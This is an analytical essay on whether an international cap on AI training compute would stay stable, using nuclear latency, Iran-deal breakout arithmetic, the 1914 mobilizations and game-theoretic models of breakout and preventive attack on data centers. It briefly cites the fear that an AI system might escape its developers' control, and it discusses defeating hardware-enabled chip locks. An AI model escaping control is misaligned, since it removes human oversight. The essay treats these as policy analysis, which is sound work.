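Schelling's account of false alarms needs less adjustment to apply to AI than any other nuclear idea. A short response margin, like the fear of a surprise attack, leads a government to accept weaker evidence, which gives its rival reason to lower its own standard. Preemptive wars have been rare, but this process requires only two states that must judge unclear signs quickly and know that the other is doing the same. It can happen even if neither government is aggressive and neither could disarm the other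 with a first strike.

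## Nuclear latency and the race to rearm

Schelling and Wohlstetter worried about bombers and missiles that already existed. Under a compute cap, neither side would have the prohibited AI system, and each would worry about how quickly the other could build it. The closest nuclear parallel is latency, the ability to produce a weapon quickly without yet having it. Japan is the usual example, since it has the nuclear industry to make a bomb and has chosen not to. Strategists have also considered what would happen if every nuclear power disarmed and became latent, and they disagree about whether the ability to rebuild would keep the peace or start a race to rearm.

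### Schelling's nervous world

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but said it wanted only peaceful explosives. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalls comparing the question of whether India had the bomb in 1976 to whether Switzerland has an army. Switzerland doesn't really have one, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought a more useful answer was a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that has built them before might need only a few weeks, so disarmament would leave every former nuclear power with a short schedule.

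Schelling then imagined a major war, or the approach of one, in this disarmed world. Each government would expect the others to start rebuilding, so it would start too. Whoever finished first could bomb its rivals' laboratories and plutonium stores while it went on building, or demand that they admit inspectors to dismantle everything. Each government could honestly call this self-defense. Schelling therefore expected the former nuclear powers to keep hair-trigger plans for rearming, with their rivals' facilities already targeted. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and the world would be a nervous one. He had studied deterrence between disarmed states since the early 1960s, around the time he and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

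Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, had a similar fear. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) quotes his warning that a state with a lead in rearming might feel obliged to "perform a great public service" by ending the race before its opponent caught up, and the surest way to do that would be to attack.

Schelling cites the political scientist Charles Glaser as one of the few people to question openly whether total disarmament was a good goal. Glaser argues that a rearmament race is less dangerous if both sides can rebuild at the same speed, if that speed is slow, if each side would quickly detect the other's start, and if the means of rebuilding would survive an attack. Negotiators of a compute cap could help meet the first three conditions by matching chip stocks, keeping them small and inspecting them. They could do little about the fourth because data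 centers are so exposed to attack.

Glaser also objected on political grounds that rivals who trusted each other enough to disarm safely would already be in little danger of nuclear war, so disarming would gain them little. It might even harm their relations, because governments whose security depended on small differences in readiness would have to worry about every minor quarrel. This objection is weaker against a compute cap, because two friendly states would still have a reason to limit AI training if they feared that the system might escape their control, which a bomb does not do.

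### Can the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

The opposing view dates from 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an early American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear plants. Because the authority could not have stopped a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, the report proposed spreading them among the main powers, so that if one country seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and nobody would gain an advantage.

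Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought abolition was possible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. His treaty would have let states keep regulated preparations for making nuclear weapons, at an agreed level of readiness. In the phrase that Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", because a cheater would know that its rivals would soon have weapons too.

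Under the virtual arsenals that Michael Mazarr described in a 1997 book, states would take their nuclear weapons apart, for example by storing warheads away from missiles, but keep the ability to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. This would make an accidental launch much less likely, but it would also give states very little time to react if another state began reassembling.

Kenneth Waltz, who thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace, replied that factories cannot stop other factories from producing. He argued that only finished weapons deter, and that states without them would worry constantly about falling behind in the ability to make them quickly. Mazarr answered that states were very unlikely to adopt plans for firing each weapon as soon as they had reassembled it. Ford finds little basis for this confidence. Whatever its official plans, the side that rearmed faster would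 have a strong reason to attack while it alone had weapons, unless the slower side's facilities were invulnerable.

Ford's argument is stronger, but Schell's could still work if attacking the slower side would not prevent it from rebuilding. If a state has rebuilt ten nuclear weapons one month after its rival rebuilt fifty, it can still destroy ten cities, so the rival's lead matters only during that month. Whether the same is true of AI depends on whether the first state to build a much stronger system would gain a lasting advantage, which is disputed. B's threat to restart training would deter A from breaking out if B could soon build a comparable system. But if a month's lead could grow until nobody could close it, the threat would do little to deter A, which might see B's preparations mainly as a reason to hurry.

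Schell later acknowledged how much his scheme depended on countries matching a violator's rearmament. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Brookings (2012) published an argument that an abolition treaty would therefore need clear rules for when major powers may rearm after a violation. Such rules might prevent a small breach from setting off a general arms race, though a frightened government could also use them as an excuse to rearm.

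### Why small violations matter more at low numbers

Schelling's warning about low limits on missiles applies most strongly to a limit of zero, where even a few hidden weapons could decide a war. Kahn concluded that a total ban works only if almost nobody ever cheats, while a treaty that permits larger arsenals can tolerate some violations.

Verification could not remove the problem. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he expected any responsible government to hide some and to assume that others had too. Even states that kept honest records would be unsure of about 5 percent of the bomb material they had produced, according to an estimate Glaser cites. In the mid-1990s, that was enough for the United States and Russia to make about 5,000 weapons and for China to make about 100.

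Unlike a hidden bomb, which is ready to use, hidden chips have to run for a long time before they produce anything dangerous. Suppose the prohibited AI system needs 100,000 chip-years of training, the work of 100,000 chips for a year. State A hides 10,000 chips and trains on them for a year before State B finds out. Both states then switch all their declared chips to building the system. The numbers are invented. The table counts time from the day of discovery and assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips and that nobody attacks.

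| Declared chips in each state | A finishes after | B finishes after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 33 days | 37 days | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 20,000 | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Kahn's point holds for A's lead, which grows from four days to two years as the declared stocks shrink. But B also has much longer to respond. In the bottom row, it has three years to negotiate, impose sanctions or take more forceful action before A finishes. In the top row, cheating gains A almost nothing, but either state could break out in about five weeks without cheating. Large stocks therefore reduce the advantage of hidden chips but make open breakout faster. Small stocks look better to a government that fears having no time to act.

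This holds only as long as A has too few hidden chips to complete the system. If better training methods cut the requirement to 10,000 chip-years, A's hidden cluster would complete the system on the day B discovered the cluster, however many declared chips B had. The cap would then have the same weakness as a total ban on bombs, where one missed violation can be decisive.

### When latency deters and when it invites attack

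A fully disarmed world has never existed, so Schelling and Schell had to argue from theory. Researchers have since studied individual countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, found that 33 countries had at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways to make bomb material. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

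Many of their leaders thought that the ability to build nuclear weapons gave them influence even if they didn't build any. Before North Korea's first nuclear test, its officials handed a jar of plutonium to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and told the visiting Americans that they had now seen the country's deterrent, although they had seen no weapon. Fuhrmann distinguishes three threats that a latent state can pose. It can threaten to build weapons if a rival crosses some line, it can threaten to build them and then use them, and if it is close enough to a bomb, rivals may fear that it already has one.

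The weakness of these threats is that the punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to win before the latent state finishes a weapon. Fuhrmann thinks latency would not protect a country from a rapid invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 unless the country was within days of having a bomb. Preparing to build a bomb can also provoke the attack that the state hoped to deter.

He argues that the outcome depends heavily on whether the latent state seems content to stop where it is. To test this, he compared pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010, using their United Nations votes to measure how closely their foreign policies agreed. When one rival gained the ability to make bomb material but showed restraint, agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent for at least the next six years. When it raced for a bomb, agreement fell by 10 to 32 percent. In other tests, restrained latent states faced fewer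 international crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States that raced faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are an indirect measure of whether two states will fight. The statistics also classify what a state was doing, whereas its rivals react to what they think it is doing. Fuhrmann notes that Israeli officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions, and for this reason he came to treat the statistics as secondary to his case studies. He sees some reason to think deterrence could continue in a disarmed world. But his latent states existed alongside nuclear-armed countries, and several relied on American protection. The evidence is less informative about two great powers that are both latent and both expect the winner of a race to dominate.

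*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies how states use latency to win concessions, mainly from the United States. A state has to convince Washington that it might build a bomb and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. The threat is not believable if the state has too little technology, and the promise to stop becomes hard to believe if it has too much. Volpe examines the histories of Japan, South Korea and North Korea and finds a "sweet spot" in between, around the point where a country can make bomb material.

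A compute cap depends more on each state's promise not to break out than on its threat to do so if a rival cheats. A state that could break out in three weeks could easily convince its rival of that ability, but would have great trouble convincing it that the ability would never be used. Its ability to match a violation might deter cheating in quiet times, but in a crisis the same ability could look like preparation for a race. Longer breakout times make the promise easier to believe, because a state that changed its mind would have to behave suspiciously for months before it gained anything.

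### How the Iran deal calculated a year

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an attempt to keep a latent nuclear state at a known distance from a bomb. Its negotiators defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms, from natural uranium takes roughly 5,300 SWU. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, performs about 0.9 SWU a year.

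Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and some 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to the level used in power reactors takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. With this stockpile, Iran needed only about 1,300 more separative work units (SWU) to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, which 10,000 running centrifuges could supply in just under two months. The US government estimated two to three months.

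The deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which together perform about 4,550 SWU a year. They would need about fourteen months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Starting from that stock instead would cut the time by a little over two months, to about a year.

Both limits were necessary to reach a one-year breakout time. By the same arithmetic, cutting only the centrifuges would have resulted in a breakout time of about three and a half months, and cutting only the stockpile while 10,000 machines kept running would have resulted in about six. The calculation also depends on how well the centrifuges work. At 1.2 SWU each, breakout time falls from a year to about nine months.

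A compute cap would need a similar calculation. Chips are comparable to centrifuges, and better training methods to more efficient centrifuges. Stored models resemble enriched uranium because much of the effort has already gone into them. A cap that removed most of a country's chips but let it keep a model close to the prohibited level would repeat the mistake of cutting the centrifuges and leaving the stockpile. Iran reduced its stockpile mostly by shipping uranium to Russia, but a state that sends a model abroad can keep a copy.

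A secret plant would have made the one-year breakout time irrelevant, so inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts. For AI, chip factories are an obvious place for similar checks. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then installed better centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60 percent. In early 2023 an American defense official said the breakout time had fallen to about twelve days. Two years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

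### Where chips differ from centrifuges

Iran could shut down about half of its running centrifuges without losing any electricity, because it bought fuel for its one power reactor from Russia. AI chips have many more civilian uses, and a country that gave up half of its chips would have to cut back services that its companies and public agencies depend on. Negotiators therefore have less room to lengthen breakout time by removing equipment. Civilian use also makes it harder to show the restraint that Fuhrmann found so important. Enriching uranium to 90 percent has few believable civilian purposes, whereas a large training run might produce either a medical research tool or the prohibited system.

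Unlike uranium, AI can speed up its own development, so breakout time could shrink even while every state obeys the compute cap. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed to about a third each year, and the number of chips stayed the same, a twelve-month breakout time would fall to four months after one year and to about six weeks after two. Iran's breakout time fell sharply after the nuclear deal collapsed, but breakout time under a compute cap could fall that sharply with the agreement still in force, unless the states also restricted research or kept removing chips.

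The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons. In Schelling's disarmed world, the winner of the race to rearm would be the only state with the bomb, and the loser could not retaliate. The loser of an AI race would still have its nuclear forces on the day its rival finished, so neither side would have as urgent a reason to attack. But the nuclear forces that protect each country's data centers from attack would also protect a breakout. Other countries could put pressure on Iran partly because it could not respond with nuclear weapons.

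## Breaking out first in a political crisis

A state that fears a rival's breakout could bomb the rival's data centers, but this is dangerous if the rival has nuclear weapons. It could instead break out itself, on its own territory and without killing anyone. In a crisis, two governments that would both rather keep the cap could therefore abandon it because each expects the other to.

### How the pressure builds

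Suppose B sees a 5 percent chance, before the collision at sea in the hypothetical crisis, that A will break out in the coming months. After the collision, influence shifts in both capitals toward officials who never liked the cap, and either government might expel the other's inspectors. B raises its estimate to 20 percent.

Both governments prepare for the cap to fail. A wants to be able to resume training quickly if B does, so it recalls engineers from other work, copies stored models to its largest data centers and moves customers off some of its chips. A has not started a prohibited training run and may never start one. But the meters and cameras that verify the cap would show chips going idle, and B's spies might notice that the engineers have moved. A state planning to break out first would take the same steps as one preparing to follow, so B raises its estimate of the chance that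 A plans to break out first to 40 percent.

In the reciprocal fear game, the example that included accident risk gave a threshold of one third for breaking out. B therefore does better by waiting at 20 percent and by breaking out at 40 percent, although at 40 percent it would still prefer a working cap. A has watched B make similar preparations and faces the same choice.

Both estimates rise because each side's preparations give the other new evidence, and the preparations also make a quick breakout easier.

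### The mobilizations of 1914

Schelling described a similar sequence at the start of the First World War in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) excerpts at length. The armies of continental Europe depended on reservists, who had to travel to the frontier by rail with their horses, food and ammunition. Arriving first was a great advantage, and stopping halfway would have thrown the whole operation into confusion. Countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would have taken to start one, so precautions looked like an attack. Russia could have mobilized against Austria alone, which would not have threatened Germany. But it could not then have switched to full mobilization, so mobilizing only against Austria would have exposed it to a German attack.

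In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how much this machinery mattered. Trachtenberg, a historian, stresses the secret measures Russia chose on 24 and 25 July to speed up a later mobilization. Germany found out about them. Its war plan relied on defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Russia ordered general mobilization two days later.

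Yet Trachtenberg doubts that politicians lost control to military schedules. Russian leaders knew their military measures were risky, which is why they tried to hide them. Governments on both sides gave very little thought to what settlement Austria and Russia might both accept. He adds that governments often compromise because of the danger of war, so military preparations and diplomacy are hard to separate. In his reply, the political scientist Dale Copeland goes further, arguing that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia became too strong, so the order of the mobilizations hardly matters. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland about Germany.

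If these critics are right, short breakout times would probably not destroy a cap that both governments badly wanted to keep. They would do more damage if one government was already willing to gamble, perhaps because it thought the cap was slowly weakening its position. The 1914 case supports the claim that secret preparations can frighten a rival into hurrying, but it is much weaker evidence that they can cause a conflict by themselves.

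A training run is also easier to interrupt than a mobilization. Engineers routinely save partly trained models and can resume from them later, so A could pause for talks without losing much. Staying ready to start is more expensive. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling points out that bombers sent up on alert burn fuel and tire their crews, so they are less ready after they land than before they took off. This can push a government to use them while it can. A would face a mild form of this pressure if it kept thousands of chips idle. Each day would cost it money and interrupt services, and eventually it would have to start training or give the chips back to customers while B might still be ready.

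### Why withdrawal notice gives little protection

Treaties usually let members leave after a notice period, which gives the others time to adjust. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years, which was a useful warning because battleships took years to build. The START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and its successor, New START, required three. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. About 70% of the 86 international agreements in a survey he cites require more notice than that.

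If a breakout takes three months, a state that gave twelve months' notice and waited would give its rival four times as long as it needed to build the prohibited system. Under MIRI's draft, the state would also have to surrender its chip clusters before leaving. A government that wanted to race would therefore ignore the notice period, or announce its withdrawal and start training the same day. Finke expects that a great power that broke the agreement would mainly lose its reputation, unless the members could switch off each other's chips. That loss matters in ordinary times, but a government that expects a war, or expects the cap to collapse within weeks, may not care much.

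Giving notice could start the race. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdraws to pursue superintelligence, others might follow. The remaining members would also have to wonder, throughout the year of notice, whether the departing state was really waiting. Under the rule, though, a state that openly resumes training before its notice expires has clearly broken the agreement, so the others can discuss how to respond without first arguing about whether a violation has occurred.

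### What a two-month lead could buy

There is good reason to doubt that breaking out first would gain much. Suppose A and B each need three months to build the prohibited system. A starts secretly, and B takes two months to notice and decide to follow. (B responds faster here than in the earlier example because it is already on alert and does not wait for confirmation.) A finishes after three months and B after five, so A's lead equals B's two-month delay.

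If each state needed a year, A would finish after twelve months and B after fourteen, so A would still lead by two months. As long as the breakout times are equal, shortening them does not lengthen the lead. An open breakout would gain even less, because B could follow within days if it was prepared. On this argument, a government tempted to go first should care about how slowly its rival reacts rather than how fast both can build.

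The arithmetic is right, but its importance depends on what A could do in two months. Existing leads suggest A could not do much. Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that lead has not allowed the United States to stop China's AI development. Even if A's new system designed better weapons, A would have to build and test them and train people to use them, which would usually take longer than two months. Software could work faster. A might use the system to break into B's data centers and ruin its training run before B finished, which would make the two-month lead much longer.

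A lead could also be worth more near the prohibited level than it is today. Gan models progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes eighteen months. Because better AI speeds up the research, the first half of the gain in capability takes about fifteen months and the second half only three. In Gan's model, a state two months behind trails by about 3 percent of the total gain near the start and about 40 percent when the leader finishes. These figures rest on assumptions, not observed progress, but they show why the seven-month gap may be a poor guide.

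The reason the breakout is short also matters. If a state can finish in three months because it kept a model close to the prohibited level, two months of work is worth the same as in a longer breakout. But if the breakout is short because the state has a huge number of chips, or AI that does research very quickly, A will make more progress in those two months, and its lead may keep growing afterwards. In the second case, short breakout times do make going first more attractive, even though the lead in months is the same.

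In Gan's example of two equal countries, monitoring that both would agree to pay for can deter cheating on a pause only if a cheater needs at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive lead. If a six-month lead is decisive, the pause is never stable. If it takes a twelve-month lead, the pause is stable for about a year, until growing computing power lets a cheater get that far ahead too quickly. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the minimum to about three and a half months, so a stable pause would still be impossible if a two-month lead were decisive, at least with the values Gan assigns to winning and losing.

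Governments might also rush to gain a lead that is worth very little. Van Evera (1984), like Jervis, argues that Europeans before 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking. With AI, governments would know even less about how much a lead is worth, since nobody has seen the prohibited system and each side's experts might give a different estimate.

B can reduce A's possible lead by preparing to restart quickly. If B cuts its delay from two months to one week, A gains only a week by going first. But these are the same preparations that alarmed A earlier. They make the cap safer only if A believes B would use them to respond to a restart, and they make it more dangerous if A thinks B plans to restart first. The inspections in MIRI's draft could shorten the delay with less risk of alarming A. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping members could safely wait for a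 ruling before they acted.

### When one state is faster

Equal breakout times are unlikely. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling warned that if disarmed states needed different amounts of time to rebuild nuclear weapons, the difference could be decisive. The table shows what happens if A needs three months, B needs three months or longer, and each takes two months to notice that the other has started.

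| B's breakout time | A starts first | Both start together | B starts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A leads by 2 months | Tie | B leads by 2 months |
| 4 months | A leads by 3 months | A leads by 1 month | B leads by 1 month |
| 5 months | A leads by 4 months | A leads by 2 months | Tie |
| 8 months | A leads by 7 months | A leads by 5 months | A leads by 3 months |

In the top two rows, whichever state starts first finishes first, so both have a strong reason to hurry. In the bottom row, A wins regardless of who starts first. It can wait, because it would still finish three months ahead if B cheated. Starting first would only narrow B's defeat. A surprise start therefore helps most when the two states are roughly equal, even though rough equality usually makes an agreement easier to negotiate.

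In Gan's main example, an extreme case of unequal speed, the follower has much less computing power than the leader and cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause. It overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in the fortieth month. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then. A follower that started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and would be much more dangerous.

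A large difference in speed removes one reason to break out first, but it can leave the slower state desperate. Tan describes a state that learns its rival is about to finish and rushes out an unsafe system of its own rather than accept defeat. Good verification prevents this early on, when neither side is close. Near the end it can cause such a rush, because the slower state learns from it exactly how little time is left. Tan proposes sharing the gains from AI so that the loser does not lose everything. A slow state might also try to stop the faster one by force.

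### How much breaking out first must raise the odds

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of when a state would leave an AI agreement. It has four quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1.
- Winning an AI race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0.
- d is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both sides.
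- p is the chance that the first state to leave would win, if there is no catastrophe.

Leaving first is then worth W × (1 − d) × p on average, and the agreement is stable while this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10 percent. With those values, leaving is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.74, or odds of nearly three to one. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 0.56 is enough. A higher risk of catastrophe raises the required chance again. With W still at 2, it is 0.75 when d is one third, and leaving is never worthwhile when d is above one half.

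In this model, the catch-up argument bears on p, A's chance of winning. If B could follow within a week, p would stay close to one half and leaving would look foolish, but p could be far higher if a two-month lead allowed A to sabotage B's training. Aarne and Petrie count defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. A government that thought it could live with losing would find racing more attractive than it is in the model.

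The model also assumes that a state that stays in the agreement can count on the other side to stay too, which a crisis puts in doubt. The results below combine Aarne and Petrie's payoffs with the reciprocal-fear threshold, assuming that each side has an even chance of winning if both leave together. W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent throughout.

| First state's chance of winning | Leave if the rival's chance of leaving is above |
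|---|---|
| 0.55 | 79% |
| 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.74 | About 0% |

All five rows describe an agreement that is stable as long as the two sides trust each other. In the crisis at sea, B's estimate rose from 5 percent to 20 percent and then to 40 percent. If going first gave a 60 percent chance of winning, B would still wait. At 65 percent, B would break out after seeing A's preparations, and at 70 percent it would break out after the collision alone. A fairly small change in the value of a head start therefore determines whether the cap survives the same crisis.

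Aarne and Petrie use their model to compare two ways of governing AI chips. Both rely on a security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. In a verification agreement, the processor reports what the chip is doing, but the chip's owner can still break the rules. In an agreement with built-in rules, the chip refuses prohibited work, and nobody can change the rules without the consent of all or most members.

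Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than built-in rules, even though built-in rules would prevent a frightened government from simply ordering its engineers to resume training. If A breaks a verification agreement, B can resume training as soon as it finds out. But if A secretly discovers how to defeat built-in rules, it can train while B's chips remain locked. B would have to find its own way around the locks or get the members to change the rules, and A might be able to veto the change. B would therefore take longer to follow, which would improve A's odds of winning.

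Aarne and Petrie prefer verification to built-in rules, except for violations that could be decisive within hours, before B could respond even with unlocked chips. Built-in rules would then be safer because they could prevent the violation. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such fast violations very plausible. Their preference for verification also depends on fast detection. If A trained undetected on hidden chips for two months, B's freedom to restart would be worth less, though built-in rules would not stop training on hidden chips that lacked the processor either.

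If an agreement that relies on verification breaks down, both states would own large numbers of unlocked chips and could turn all of them to prohibited training at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that the agreement could then suddenly give way to a very fast and dangerous race. Rules built into the chips would slow that race, since states would first have to defeat the locks or make new chips without them. Verification may therefore make the first breakout less likely but give governments less time to repair the agreement afterward.

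## Why a state might attack a rival's data centers

A state that expected to lose the race after a cap collapsed might try to end it by destroying its rival's chips. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if countries believe advanced AI will make its owner dominant, they have a reason to go to war to keep it from their adversaries. But both sides would lose people and property in a war that a bargain would have spared, so in principle both should prefer to share the gains from AI.

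In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states often fail to reach bargains that both sides would prefer to war. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. Robert Powell developed this answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, fast shifts in power can lead states to fight even when both know fighting is wasteful.

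### Why a generous offer may not prevent war

Suppose A will soon finish the prohibited AI system, and B can still attack. Each year the two states divide a prize worth 1, which could stand for territory, trade or political influence. B values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, to B.

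If B goes to war now, it wins the whole prize with probability p and pays a cost c:

War now = p/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A's new system lowers B's chance of winning a later war by Δ. The most A can offer B this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year on, A will offer only enough to keep B from fighting. That amount equals the value of the weaker war B could then start, or zero if such a war would not be worth starting:

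Best peace = 1 + δ × max(0, (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c)

Suppose p = 0.6, Δ = 0.3 and c = 1. War now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to B. War next year would be worth 3 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 today after discounting. The best peace gives B everything there is to divide this year, which is worth 1, so its total value to B is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. B therefore attacks now, even though A has made that offer.

If A also loses 1 by fighting, war is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to A and 5 to B, for a total of 8 out of a possible 10. Both states would do better with a division that gave B 6 and A 4. But A can hand over only 1 this year and would owe B the rest in later years, when A would be strong enough to refuse.

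If war would reduce B's payoff by 6 instead of 1, attacking now is worth 0 to B and peace is worth at least 1, so B waits, even though it may get nothing once A is stronger. With these values of p, Δ and δ, B attacks whenever war would reduce its payoff by less than 5.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If B's chance of winning fell by 0.05 a year for six years, instead of by 0.3 in one year as in the example, and war still cost 1, A could compensate B for each year's decline. In the first year, peace would be worth up to 5.05 to B, against 5 for war, and the gap would then grow. A finished AI system that strengthened A gradually would therefore be much less likely to cause a war than one that changed the balance of power within months.

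B might attack even though it would lose far more than 5 in a war between nuclear powers, because it may expect a limited attack to stay limited. Suppose B would lose 1 from the attack itself and another 100, ten times the value of the whole prize, if nuclear war followed. Its expected loss is below 5 if it puts the chance of nuclear war below 4 percent. A government that dreads nuclear war can therefore still order an attack if it thinks escalation is unlikely enough.

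### Doubts about the breakout and the attack

In the cases so far, B knew that A's power would grow. Under a compute cap, A's power would grow suddenly only if A chose to break out, and B might not be sure whether A had done so. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study this kind of choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If B could see every preparation and would certainly attack, A would have no reason to begin, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when A thinks it may escape notice. B then has to act on incomplete evidence, and it will sometimes attack a state that was making no such preparations, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

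The model can include this doubt by using r for B's estimate of the chance that the breakout is real. If the breakout is not real, B's position next year will be as strong as it is now. When war costs 1, B's position next year is worth 5 if the breakout is not real and 2 if it is, so the best peace is worth 5.5 − 2.7r. War is worth 5, so B prefers war when r is above about 19 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other costs of war.

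| Cost of war to B | B attacks if the chance of a real breakout is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 4.5 | 63% |
| 5 | Never |

When B expects to lose little by attacking, it needs very little evidence to do so. At the smallest loss in the table, B would attack even if it thought A was probably innocent.

The attack might also fail. A strike on data centers would at best keep B from becoming weaker, whereas victory in the model wins the whole prize. With a war cost of 1, A's finished system would lower the value of B's position next year from 5 to 2, so a strike certain to prevent that loss would be worth at most 2.7 today. If B sees a 50% chance that the breakout is real and a 50% chance that the strike would work, the expected benefit falls to about 0.7.

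The benefit is even smaller if A can rebuild. In this example, delaying the loss by one year is worth 0.27, a tenth of the value of preventing it permanently. A's engineers and stored models would probably survive, so an attack is more likely to delay the loss than prevent it. A year might be worth more if B used it to catch up or negotiate a new cap.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that an attack could even delay a rival. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. These objections are strong when states are racing openly but weaker under a compute cap like MIRI's. Inspectors would know where the declared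 data centers are, though hidden sites would still be hard to find, and a breach of the training limit would mark a clear point at which to attack.

### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined this problem for RAND, an American research organization. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

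- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available ways of attacking would be
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The expected shift corresponds to Δ, and its speed depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through an economy and a military. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly, a lagging state may feel it has time to catch up. An attack becomes more likely if AI can improve itself and change the military balance very quickly. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, assumes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that integrating AGI widely into major economies and armed forces would take more than a few years. On that assumption, the shift would look more like the six small steps in the model than the single large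 one.

An attack's effectiveness depends on which targets the attacker can reach. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power supplies and the AI models themselves, and he adds that an attacker might also go after researchers or investors. The attacker can choose the weakest of these, so the defender has to protect them all. But the attacker has to find a target whose loss would slow the rival down, which is harder when the rival has several companies working on similar systems.

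The risk to the attacker varies greatly with the method. A missile attack on an American data center could not remain anonymous, and it might start a major war. A cyberattack or quiet sabotage carries little risk, and the victim may never prove who did it. Mueller points out that if an attack carries little risk, a state has little reason not to try it, even when success is very unlikely. But the attacks that are easiest to hide also tend to do less damage. B might therefore have to choose between a deniable attack that delays A by a few weeks and an open one that might stop the training run but risks a war.

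Leaders' expectations about future conflict matter because a stronger neighbor is not always a threat. In the model, A uses all of its new strength to take as much as it can from B. Britain did not expect this from the United States around 1900, and let it become the stronger power without a fight. Burdette and Demelash count both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict. Mueller adds that China might not think an American lead is worth stopping by force. It might be content to follow closely and put the technology to better use, in which case bombing American laboratories would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

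Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. As Clark quotes them, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. The revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the original's finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

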